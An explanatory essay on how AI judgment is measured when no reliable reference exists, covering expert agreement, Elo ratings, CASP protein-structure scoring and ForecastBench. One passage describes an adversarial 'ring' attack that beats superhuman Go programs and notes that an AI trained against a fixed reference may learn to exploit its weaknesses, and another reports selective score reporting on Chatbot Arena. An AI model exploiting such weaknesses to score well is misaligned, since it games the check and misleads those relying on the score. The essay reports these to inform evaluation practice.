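# Measuring AI Judgment Where No Reliable Reference Exists

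## What it takes to measure judgment

A judgment is a choice, ranking or estimate that someone makes before anyone knows how it will turn out. A doctor judges which disease a patient has, and a scientist judges which experiment to spend the next six months on. AI systems now make both kinds of judgment, and some of their developers claim that the systems judge better than people do. Testing that claim requires something to compare the judgments with, and what is available varies greatly between fields.

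Researchers can check judgment in chess against the result of the game, and in weather forecasting against the next day's weather. Each outcome is an external yardstick, a measure that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the judgment. Many fields have no such yardstick, or have one only decades later, so researchers use substitutes. One is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for quality, such as a paper's citation count. Another is a reference judgment, such as a market price or an expert panel's verdict, against which researchers compare the AI's answer. A reference judgment contains the errors of whoever supplied it, and under some conditions those errors make the better of two judges look worse.

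### Better than whom

In July 2026, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research* that a researcher considered one of OpenAI's models better at AI research than most human interns. This is a weak claim of superiority, since interns are beginners and the claim doesn't cover the best of them. A stronger claim would be that an AI judges better than a typical expert, and a still stronger one would be that it judges better than the best expert. The claim that an AI beats the pooled judgment of a field is of a different kind, because it compares the AI with the answer that a good method of combining all the field's experts would give.

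Suppose that every expert in a field answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and that their errors are independent, meaning that one expert's mistake doesn't make another expert more or less likely to be wrong. A majority vote would then be right about 90% of the time with three experts, 94% with five, and 99% with eleven. An AI that is right 92% of the time would be more accurate than any single expert but less accurate than the majority vote of five.

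Claims about the best expert depend on identifying that person, which is difficult. Burgman, McBride and their colleagues asked experts to predict how they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts' opinions of one another were consistent but predicted actual performance poorly. A study that recruits the most respected people in a field may therefore miss the most accurate ones. Choosing the top scorer on the test itself is no more reliable. If twenty experts with a true accuracy of 80% each answer fifty questions, the top scorer will get about 90% by luck alone, and only a second set of questions would show that this person is no better than the rest.

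A typical expert, on the other hand, can be easy to beat. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), cite a review of 136 comparisons between clinicians' judgments and those of mechanical rules, mostly in psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63 comparisons and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65. They also describe an experiment by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgments and ran it on new cases. The model was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It contained no knowledge that the clinician lacked but, unlike the clinician, it always gave the same answer to the same evidence. An AI could likewise outdo a typical expert just by applying the field's ordinary knowledge more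 consistently. Pooling experts' judgments removes much of this inconsistency, so comparing the AI with the pooled judgment is a far better test of whether it has found anything the field has missed.

### References whose errors nobody can predict

A reference judgment can be very useful without being correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, took a standard for this from economics. Under this standard, described in Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an agent is efficient relative to you in some domain if it never makes an error that you can systematically predict. Its estimates may be badly wrong, but you cannot tell beforehand whether they are too high or too low.

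The model for the idea is the price of a share in a liquid market, where many people can buy and sell quickly and cheaply. *Hollywood Intelligence*, an online essay that Yudkowsky co-wrote, describes an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he enjoyed Super Mario. The people selling to him have heard of Super Mario too. If they hadn't, the first fund to discover the game would have bought shares until the price reflected it. Anyone who can see that a price is too low can profit by buying, which raises the price until there is no profit left to make. The only errors that remain are those nobody can foresee. If a share trades at $100 and will trade at either $90 or $110 next month, today's price will turn out to be wrong, but nobody knows which way to bet as long as the two outcomes look equally likely to everyone.

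Efficiency is always relative to someone. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, is efficient relative to an ordinary player, who should doubt their own analysis when one of his moves looks strange. He is not efficient relative to Stockfish, a chess program that finds his mistakes. A moderate advantage in skill is not enough for efficiency. According to the essay, a somewhat stronger opponent will win most of your games but still make blunders that you correctly recognise.

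A large organisation full of experts does not automatically qualify either. The Arbital entry observes that a company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive. Many investors had seen for years that keeping the executive was a mistake, but they could not profit by correcting it, so it persisted. Most expert panels have the same problem, because an outsider who notices that a panel is biased usually cannot change its verdict the way a trader can move the price of a mispriced share.

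The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected, in the comments on the entry, that almost nothing of interest requires efficiency. He argued that people usually care about systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and that neither the safety problem nor the economic value changes much when a system becomes smarter in every way. For comparing judges, this seems right about the AI, which can be a better diagnostician than any doctor and still make errors that a doctor could predict. Efficiency matters much more as a property of the reference.

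When the reference is efficient relative to the judge under test, each departure from it is evidence of a mistake, even before the outcome is known. An amateur who prefers a different move from Stockfish's is very probably wrong, and researchers can use market prices in a similar way when they score AI forecasts. An efficient reference also gives success a clear meaning. A judge that repeatedly and correctly predicts which way a liquid market is wrong has outdone the combined knowledge of everyone who trades in it. Without such a reference, a disagreement between an AI and an expert shows only that at least one of them is wrong, and the AI gets the same score whether it blundered or saw further than the expert.

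### When human experts deserve trust

If no market or engine is available, the reference is usually a group of people, and its value depends on how they acquired their skill. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick decisions turn out well. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed, and they settled on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relation to what happens next. The expert must also have had long practice in that environment, with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

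Neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Long-term political forecasters meet neither condition, and when Philip Tetlock followed such experts for years, they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Individual stock pickers have poor judgment for the same reason that the market price is a good reference, which is that the price already reflects any public clue to a share's future. A strong reference can therefore exist even where individual experts are weak, provided that some mechanism combines what they know and penalizes their mistakes.

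Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he made his predictions come true by spreading the disease.

In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau gave an earlier explanation of why some experts do well and others badly. One group of researchers had found experts full of biases while another had found them impressively able, and he traced the conflict to the fields each group had studied. The critics had looked mainly at experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and the admirers at experts in stable domains such as physics. In his theory, competence depends on the expert's knowledge, psychological traits, cognitive skills and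 decision strategies, and on whether the task has suitable characteristics. His review found real expertise in astronomers, livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and mathematicians, and poor performance in stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they do some parts of their work well and others badly. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a similar consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

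Prompt, clear feedback trains good experts and also provides an external standard for testing an AI's judgment. Where that feedback is missing, researchers have to use experts as the reference, even though experts in those fields are the least qualified to serve as one. Asking the experts how sure they are does not help much. Kahneman and Klein report that confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, even when the evidence is weak, and that people have no inner signal that distinguishes sound intuitions from faulty ones.

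### Scoring by agreement

Many studies nevertheless score an AI by how often it agrees with experts, and use the rate at which experts agree with each other as the human level to beat. Whether this method works depends on how the experts' errors are distributed.

The experts in the earlier example are right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and err independently. Two of them agree 68% of the time, because both are right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). A perfect judge agrees with an expert whenever the expert is right, which is 80% of the time. This is 12 points above the human level of 68%, so agreement with experts can reveal superior skill in this case.

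Now suppose the experts share a blind spot. On 20% of the questions they all give the same wrong answer, and on the rest each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two experts always agree inside the blind spot and agree 82% of the time outside it (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so their overall agreement is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.82, or about 86%. The perfect judge never agrees with them inside the blind spot and agrees with each expert 90% of the time outside it, so its overall agreement is 0.80 × 0.90, or 72%. A researcher who sees only these two overall figures will conclude that the AI falls well short of a human expert.

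It does not take a large blind spot to produce this reversal. Write *s* for the share of questions on which all the experts err together and *a* for their accuracy on the rest. The perfect judge scores below the human level whenever *s*/(1 − *s*) is greater than (2*a* − 1)(1 − *a*). With *a* at 90%, shared error on 7.4% of the questions is enough. The right-hand side never exceeds one eighth, so once the experts share errors on more than one question in nine, a perfect judge looks worse than a human no matter how accurate the experts are elsewhere. (Questions with many possible answers are a little more forgiving, because independent errors then rarely coincide, but even there the limit is one in five.)

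The score also fails to separate excellent judges from poor ones. In the example with the 20% blind spot, the perfect judge agrees with an expert 72% of the time. A judge who shares the blind spot and does only moderately well outside it can match that score while being right on only 55% of all questions. A judge who shares the blind spot but makes no other mistakes agrees with the expert 92% of the time. Choosing among AI systems by agreement would therefore favour one that had copied the field's error, which a model that learns from the field's writings could easily do.

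A bigger panel helps only when experts' errors are independent. In that case, the majority of a large panel is nearly always right, so a perfect judge nearly always matches it. With the shared blind spot, the majority is wrong on the same 20% of questions however many experts join, so a perfect judge matches it 80% of the time and an ordinary expert 92%. Researchers like to see high agreement between experts as a sign that a question is well posed, but here the shared error produces part of that agreement. Statistical methods can estimate accuracy from patterns of agreement, but they need some assumption about how errors are correlated.

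In November 2026, many experts were found to have shared an error about matrix multiplication. Matrices are square tables of numbers, and computer scientists had long wanted to know how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two of them must grow with their size *n*. The textbook method takes about *n*³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to roughly 2.371. It cannot go below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that many researchers expected 2 to be the true value. Their grounds were thin. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributed opinions on the matter to "a sense of how the world should be." OpenAI's models then proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4, and the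 proof-checking program Lean has verified that value.

A judge who had answered 9/4 a few years earlier would have failed a test marked by specialists' majority opinion. Not everyone made this error. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalled doubting colleagues who expressed "extreme confidence" in 2, though only because he saw no strong argument on either side. Mathematicians still belong on Shanteau's list of real experts, since they get clear feedback on whether a proof works, but they may get feedback on a guess about a famous open problem only once in a career.

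People who agree without proof are sometimes right, too. Bill Gasarch, another computer scientist, admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he never considered that anyone might prove 9/4 optimal, even after OpenAI had published a method that reached it. He compares this to the problem of trisecting an angle with ruler and compass. For a long time people were sure that no such construction existed, though they had no proof or even an idea of what one would look like, and they were right. A survey of experts before either proof would have found broad agreement on both questions, and the answers would not have shown which agreement was mistaken.

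## Games and protein structures, where results settle the matter

Players can sometimes settle a disagreement about a chess or Go position quickly by finishing the game. One game is a noisy test because the weaker player sometimes wins, but a rating system can combine many games into a reliable measure of skill.

### How Elo ratings work

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, designed the system that chess and many other games now use. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how the players will do against each other. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If player A has rating *Ra* and player B has rating *Rb*, A's expected score per game is

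1 / (1 + 10^((*Rb* − *Ra*)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each expect half a point. If A is rated 200 points higher, the exponent is −0.5. Since 10^−0.5 is about 0.316, A's expected score is 1/1.316, or about 76%. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds in A's favour by ten.

After each game the system adds *K* × (actual score − expected score) to a player's rating, where the constant *K* sets how quickly ratings change. The calculation doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the moves. With *K* at 20, the favourite in this example gains 4.8 points for a win, drops 5.2 for a draw and drops 15.2 for a loss. If both players have the same *K*, the opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Players who score higher than expected keep gaining points until their expected scores match their results.

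### Showing that a program outplays every human

In most fields it is hard to identify the best experts. In games, rating lists largely solve this problem, and a program can play the people at the top. In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, in a place where professionals would not normally consider playing. Some expert commentators took it for a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play estimated the chance of a person choosing the move at about one in ten thousand. The stone proved useful later in the game, and AlphaGo won. A test that scored moves by their agreement with professional opinion would have marked this one wrong.

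However, a single win is weak evidence that any one move was good, because players often win despite their mistakes. In the fourth game, Lee's move 78 was just as surprising as AlphaGo's move had been, and Lee won after AlphaGo replied badly. Later analysis with stronger programs found a reply that would have defeated Lee's idea, while AlphaGo's move holds up under analysis.

Game results measure players much better than they measure individual moves, provided there are enough games. Five games are too few to show a clear advantage, since a player would win at least four of five against an equal opponent about 19% of the time. The evidence became far stronger around New Year 2017, when a later version of AlphaGo, called Master, won sixty fast online games in a row against professionals. Even a program with a 95% chance of winning each game, which corresponds to a lead of about 500 Elo points,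 would have less than a 5% chance of a streak that long. In May 2017, Master beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0.

### Grading people with engines

Once programs could beat every human, researchers could use them to grade human moves. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth developed a statistical method for doing this in chess. An engine (a chess-playing program) first assigns a value to each reasonable move in a position. Their model then estimates how likely a player of a given strength is to choose each move. The model uses two numbers to describe how small a difference in value the player can detect and how reliably the player avoids large errors. Regan and Haworth fitted both numbers to games between people with known Elo ratings. They could then use someone's moves in a tournament to estimate the rating at which such moves would be typical.

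Grading individual moves extracts more information from each game, because a game has only one result but dozens of moves. It also lets researchers compare players from different eras, who never met and whose ratings came from different opponents. Regan and Haworth used it to check whether chess ratings had inflated since the 1970s and found little sign that they had. Regan also uses the method to look for cheating. If a player's moves match an engine's far more often than their rating would predict, they may have had help from one.

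The method scores people by their agreement with a reference, which is risky when the reference is a panel of experts. It works in chess because game results had already shown, independently of anyone's opinion, that the engine is much stronger than the people being scored. It would fail for a player stronger than the engine, who would lose marks for every move better than the engine's. Engine developers avoid this problem by having a new version play thousands of games against the old one.

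### Where a high rating misleads

Elo's formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change its predictions. A rating therefore has meaning only within a pool of players linked by games, either directly or through common opponents. Some rating lists count only games between engines. The best engines on these lists have ratings far above any human's, but the difference between an engine's rating and a human champion's does not reliably predict how a match between them would go.

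The formula also assumes that skill can be measured on a single scale. If A is rated 200 points above B, and B is 200 above C, the formula gives A ten-to-one odds of beating C, even if the two have never played. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that this assumption can fail badly. They trained programs only to beat KataGo, a Go program that is stronger than any human. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, which would put them about 600 points above it. Yet human amateurs can easily beat them, and KataGo beats those amateurs, so no set of three ratings can correctly predict the likely winner of all three matchups.

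In this attack, the attacker lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Wang and colleagues found that the attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs, without further training against them. Human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help and used it to beat superhuman programs consistently. Versions of KataGo trained specifically to resist the attack remained vulnerable to it.

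KataGo is therefore not efficient, in the sense that Yudkowsky took from economics, relative to someone who knows the trick. That person can predict that KataGo will be too optimistic about the ring, even though KataGo would easily beat them in an ordinary game. An Elo rating averages over the positions that a player's usual opponents create, and these rings almost never arise in games between people. This weakness matters little when an engine grades ordinary human games, but it matters more when developers train an AI to score well against a fixed reference, because the AI may learn to exploit the reference's weaknesses just as the attacking programs exploited KataGo's.

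### Ratings built from votes

Elo's formula works on any list of wins and losses, whatever decides them. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI language models, visitors decide them by voting. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper on private evaluation, describes how a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and picks the more helpful one. The site treats that vote as the result of a game. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

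This rating measures how likely visitors are to prefer a model's answers, which is only a proxy for how good the answers are. Some visitors can check what they read, for instance by running a piece of code. Others ask questions because they don't know the answer, and they may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, yet all votes count equally. Some systems use no human voters, such as Google's AI co-scientist, which computes Elo ratings for research ideas from its own comparisons. In all these cases the arithmetic is the same as in chess, but there is no external result, such as a won game, to base the ratings on. Chatbot Arena also has no human contestants, so even the top rating there cannot show that a model is better than a person.

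The ratings can be unreliable even as a measure of preference. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documented that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers then entered several versions of their own on the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage this way even with identical or nearly identical versions. Part of the gain is luck, as it is for the top scorer among equally good experts. Chess players can't do this, because official ratings count their bad tournaments as well as their good ones.

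*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* also raises the concern that developers may tune their models to the topics and answer styles popular on the site, which would raise the models' ratings without a matching improvement elsewhere.

### A blind test for protein structures

Outside games, predictions of protein structure can also be checked against an external standard. A protein is a chain of smaller units called amino acids, and it folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what it does. Researchers can find this shape by experiment, for example by scattering X-rays from a crystal of the protein, but the work is expensive and can take years, so they have long tried to predict the shape from the amino acid sequence alone.

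Around 1990 several groups reported rapid progress, but their methods did poorly in practical use. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, explain that some of the apparent successes may have been "postdiction", meaning that the predictors already knew the structures. In 1994 a group led by the biologist John Moult set up a contest, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), to rule this out. It has taken place every two years since.

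Experimenters tell CASP's organisers about structures they have solved but not yet published, or expect to solve soon. The organisers release only the sequences. Research groups submit their predicted structures before a deadline, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental structures. The assessors see a number instead of each group's name, so they don't know whose prediction they are scoring. The rules for the 2026 round also bar assessors from competing in the parts of the contest they assess. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* adds that the organisers deliberately pick difficult targets, so a newly solved structure chosen at random would usually be easier to predict.

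The best-known measure of accuracy in CASP is the global distance test, or GDT. It compares the positions of one particular carbon atom, the alpha carbon, in each amino acid. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one, trying many alignments to bring as many of the carbon atoms as possible close to their true positions.
2. It finds the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1 ångström of the right place (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, a little less than the width of an atom).
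3. It does the same for distances of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms.
4. It averages the four percentages, which gives a score between 0 and 100.

For example, if the four percentages are 70, 85, 95 and 98, the score is 87. Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scale. A score of about 20 means the model is mostly random, and about 50 means the overall arrangement of the chain is right. Above 80 the details are increasingly correct, and above 95 the prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data. Moult's informal threshold for competing with experiment is lower, around 90.

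Averaging over four distances prevents one bad region from ruining the score. If a prediction places 90 of 100 atoms perfectly but puts a loose tail of ten atoms 30 ångströms from its true position, its GDT score is 90. An older measure, the root-mean-square deviation, squares each error before averaging and would give about 9.5 ångströms, as if the whole structure were wrong. Studer, Robin and colleagues (2025) report in *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes* that researchers have largely abandoned this measure for comparing whole protein chains because it is sensitive to outliers. GDT ignores the side chains that branch off the backbone, so assessors use other scores alongside it.

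### AlphaFold 2 and the limits of the reference

Progress at CASP was slow and uneven for its first quarter-century. In the 2020 round AlphaFold 2, a deep-learning system from DeepMind, reached a median GDT score of 92.4. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) gives a median of 87.0 for the hardest category, proteins with no recognisable relative of known structure. On the hardest targets AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, while the best prediction from any other group scored below 60.

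The results were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, remarked during the contest that the anonymous group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues could test this with a receptor protein whose structure they had tried and failed for almost ten years to work out from their X-ray data. Nobody had the answer, so nobody could have leaked it. Only a sufficiently accurate prediction would give them the missing starting point for interpreting the data. They entered the protein as a target, and AlphaFold 2's prediction enabled them to solve the structure readily. Other groups' predictions had the right overall shape but too many local errors to help much.

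CASP also allows a comparison with human judgment, because some groups let experts adjust the predictions while others enter fully automatic servers. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the groups with human input did better for much of the contest's history. In the 2024 round, the best performer on single proteins was an automatic server. This is good evidence that, for this task, experts' adjustments no longer give their groups an advantage over the best automatic methods. The comparison is demanding because the experts were specialists who were trying to win and had access to much of the same software.

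Scores for single proteins barely changed between 2022 and 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this to the reference rather than the methods, since for most proteins the predictions already agree with experiment about as well as experimental error allows. Beyond that point, more accurate predictions may not score higher. An expert panel used as a reference has the same limitation, but CASP's assessors can go back to the raw data. In the 2024 round they compared how well the predicted and published structures fitted the original microscope measurements, and suggested possible corrections to three of the experimental structures. So when a prediction and the reference disagree, CASP can sometimes establish that the reference is wrong.

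### What the latest rounds found

Many proteins work in complexes, in which several chains fit together, and predictions for these are much less accurate than for single proteins. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues found in *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* that even the leading groups in the 2024 round predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy. Antibodies bound to their targets were particularly difficult. Related proteins in other species usually offer evolutionary clues about which parts touch, but those clues are missing for antibodies.

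In 2024, deep learning did no better than older methods at predicting the structure of RNA, a molecule related to DNA that also folds into complicated shapes. Both did very poorly unless a similar structure was already known. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect that the main cause is a lack of training data, as the public database gained only 116 RNA-only structures that year. Methods also struggled with molecules that switch between several shapes. The assessors counted five of ten such targets as partial successes, and only one of those five included a fairly accurate prediction of a shape that was not already known.

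Drug designers also need to know how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. In 2024, groups submitted rankings of binding strength that had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.42 with the measured order, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ignoring ties, this means they put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The rankings did not improve after the organisers gave the groups the experimental structures of the complexes, so knowing the exact shape was evidently not enough to judge how tightly the molecule would bind.

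CASP also tests how well methods can choose among predictions, which is closer to what a scientist does when deciding which result to trust. In 2024, participating groups received about 8,000 candidate structures for each target and had to pick the most accurate. For single proteins, the confidence scores that AlphaFold 2 attaches to its own predictions did best. The top-scoring structure was typically only 0.02 less accurate than the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.05 for the best independent methods. For complexes, the best participating method did slightly worse than a simple consensus method, which picks the candidate most similar to the others.

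AlphaFold 2's confidence scores are much more informative than human experts' confidence often is, but the same is not true of every AI system that can predict structures. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng and colleagues, December 2026) tested general-purpose AI agents that write and run their own code. The agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and known structures, but much less well without them. When they had to choose between attempts, they did barely better than chance.

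The organisers designed the seventeenth round, held in 2026, around the known weaknesses, with a separate category for antibodies and other immune complexes. The results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several tasks, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs in parallel, then evaluates the candidate structures and selects the best. These rankings do not show how much closer predictions of immune complexes have come to experimental results since 2024, because a team can rank first on a class of targets that every team predicts badly.

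### Questions that CASP leaves to people

In August 2026, Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that AlphaFold had largely accomplished the task it was built for, which was to predict a protein's structure from a sequence it was given. In CASP, the organisers give participating groups only proteins whose structures experimenters have solved or expect to solve, and the experimenters have already decided that these proteins are worth months or years of work. A group therefore gets no credit for recognising that a protein matters to a disease or for advising a laboratory to drop a project.

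A correct structure also leaves many biological questions open. Lupas and colleagues point out that it does not show how the chain reaches its final shape, or how the protein changes when conditions do. Researchers can test many such questions by experiment, one at a time, but deciding which to pursue takes a different kind of judgment, which CASP does not score. AlphaFold 2 helped Lupas's group finish the structure of a receptor that had held them up for almost a decade, but GDT scores don't measure whether that receptor was the best protein to study for those years.

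## Forecasts scored after the event

An election can't be repeated, but once the result is known, researchers can score everyone who gave a probability for it beforehand. Forecasting therefore provides an external standard for judgments about politics and economics. Philip Tetlock, whose earlier study had found political experts to be unimpressive forecasters, later helped run tournaments that identified people with unusually accurate records on resolved questions. These superforecasters became the main human reference for AI forecasting.

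### The Brier score

A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance isn't simply right or wrong when it fails to happen, so researchers need a rule for scoring probabilities. The most common one is the Brier score:

(forecast − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates. If it does, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and if it doesn't, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

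Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who thinks a cut is 80% likely and reports 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 100% or hedging at 60% would worsen it to 0.20.

More generally, if an event has a true chance *q*, the expected score of a forecast *f* is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)²

A forecaster's expected Brier score combines the unavoidable uncertainty of the event with the forecaster's own error, and lower scores are better. On a question with a true chance of 80%, even a perfect forecaster expects to score 0.16. Someone who says 90% when the true chance is 98% is eight percentage points off but expects to score only 0.026. Raw Brier scores therefore can't show which of two forecasters is better if they answered different questions.

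### How ForecastBench works

The best-known comparison of AI with superforecasters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark made up only of questions that nobody can answer when the forecasts are due. The institute releases a new set every two weeks and scores the forecasts as the outcomes become known.

Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and ask whether an event will happen. A program generates the other half from regularly updated datasets. One such question might be whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Forecasters answer each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

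AI systems and superforecasters have mostly answered different questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts their scores for difficulty. Its *How well can large language models predict the future?* outlines the method. For a market question, difficulty is the Brier score of the market price, which the institute subtracts from the forecaster's raw score. If a forecaster gives 70% to an event that happens, the raw score is 0.09. If the market price was 60%, the market scores 0.16 and the forecaster's adjusted score is −0.07, which is better than the market. If the price was 90%, the market scores 0.01 and the adjusted score is +0.08, which is worse.

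Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect, and estimates all the effects together. This can compare forecasters who answered no questions in common, provided that other forecasters answered questions from both of their question sets.

### From a clear gap to likely parity

Superforecasters clearly beat every AI system in the first round with human forecasters, in July 2024. Karger and colleagues found that the best models did only about as well as the median of people with little or no forecasting experience, even when the models could read the news and see the market price.

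Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the superforecasters' lead had fallen to 0.017 Brier points by January 2026. The best score from an AI system had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year, so closing the gap would take about another year at that rate. They projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

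Such projections are fragile because they depend on the scale used to score the forecasts. In March the Forecasting Research Institute began reporting a Brier Index, which equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* put parity at March 2027 on the old scale and May 2027 on the new one. The dates differ, even though the forecasts were the same, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other.

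Parity seems to have come sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). Differences this large could easily arise by chance between equally accurate forecasters, but that doesn't prove the forecasters are equal. The institute describes the evidence as more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

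In preliminary results, seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions, where it helps to look up figures and work out how often similar changes have happened before. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI system had done before. This is more surprising because market questions more often concern one-off events.

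The human forecasts in this comparison still dated from 2024. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

### Disputes over the parity finding

The old human baseline drew the sharpest criticism. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objected that AI systems had kept improving while the human baseline had not been updated. The superforecasters in the baseline had also worked largely alone and revised their forecasts little, whereas the company's own forecasters discuss questions and update their answers. Good Judgment cites experimental evidence that teams outperform individuals.

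The difficulty adjustment addresses part of this objection. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked whether the human round had an unusually favourable mix of market questions. Correcting for the mix moved the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. But the adjustment assumes that market prices are as accurate now as they were in 2024. If they have improved, today's AI systems face a tougher reference than the superforecasters did. No adjustment can supply the forecasts a team would have made after discussion, so the result doesn't show parity with superforecasters at their best.

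For a fresh round, the institute will have to decide whether the human reference should include AI help. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that top human forecasters already use AI for research.

Luck is another concern when several hundred entries compete. Dominus tested whether each of 527 entries had beaten the market price. Only two, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, passed the usual statistical threshold. Some 437 entries were clearly worse than the market. If none of the other 90 had a real advantage, chance alone would still have produced about two passes. Neither result remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

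Dominus replies that the superforecasters and Cassi both deserve a separate look because other people had singled them out before the analysis began. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it already ranked first, presumably on some of the same questions.

Earlier claims of parity faced a different problem, the risk of leaked answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that live tests can take months or longer. Developers therefore often run backtests, in which a system forecasts past events using only information from before they happened. A backtest fails if the answer leaks in, which can happen through the model's training data or through a search that returns a page updated after the event.

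Months before the live result, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) reported in *AIA Forecaster* that their forecaster matched superforecasters in a backtest. They built a system to detect leaked information and also ran a small live test, in which the forecaster was competitive with market prices. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, used four layers of protection against leaks, including date filters and a second model that screened search results. An audit still found leaked information in about 1.5% of the remaining results.

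That rate adds up because a forecaster reads many search results for each question. With twenty results per question and independent leaks, about 26% of questions would include at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster, which would lower the figure, and many will not reveal the answer. But if leaks gave away the answer to one question in ten, a system with an average score of 0.10 would improve by about 0.01, more than half the gap between AI and superforecasters in January. Backtests are useful for comparing versions of a system, but claims of parity with superforecasters need live questions.

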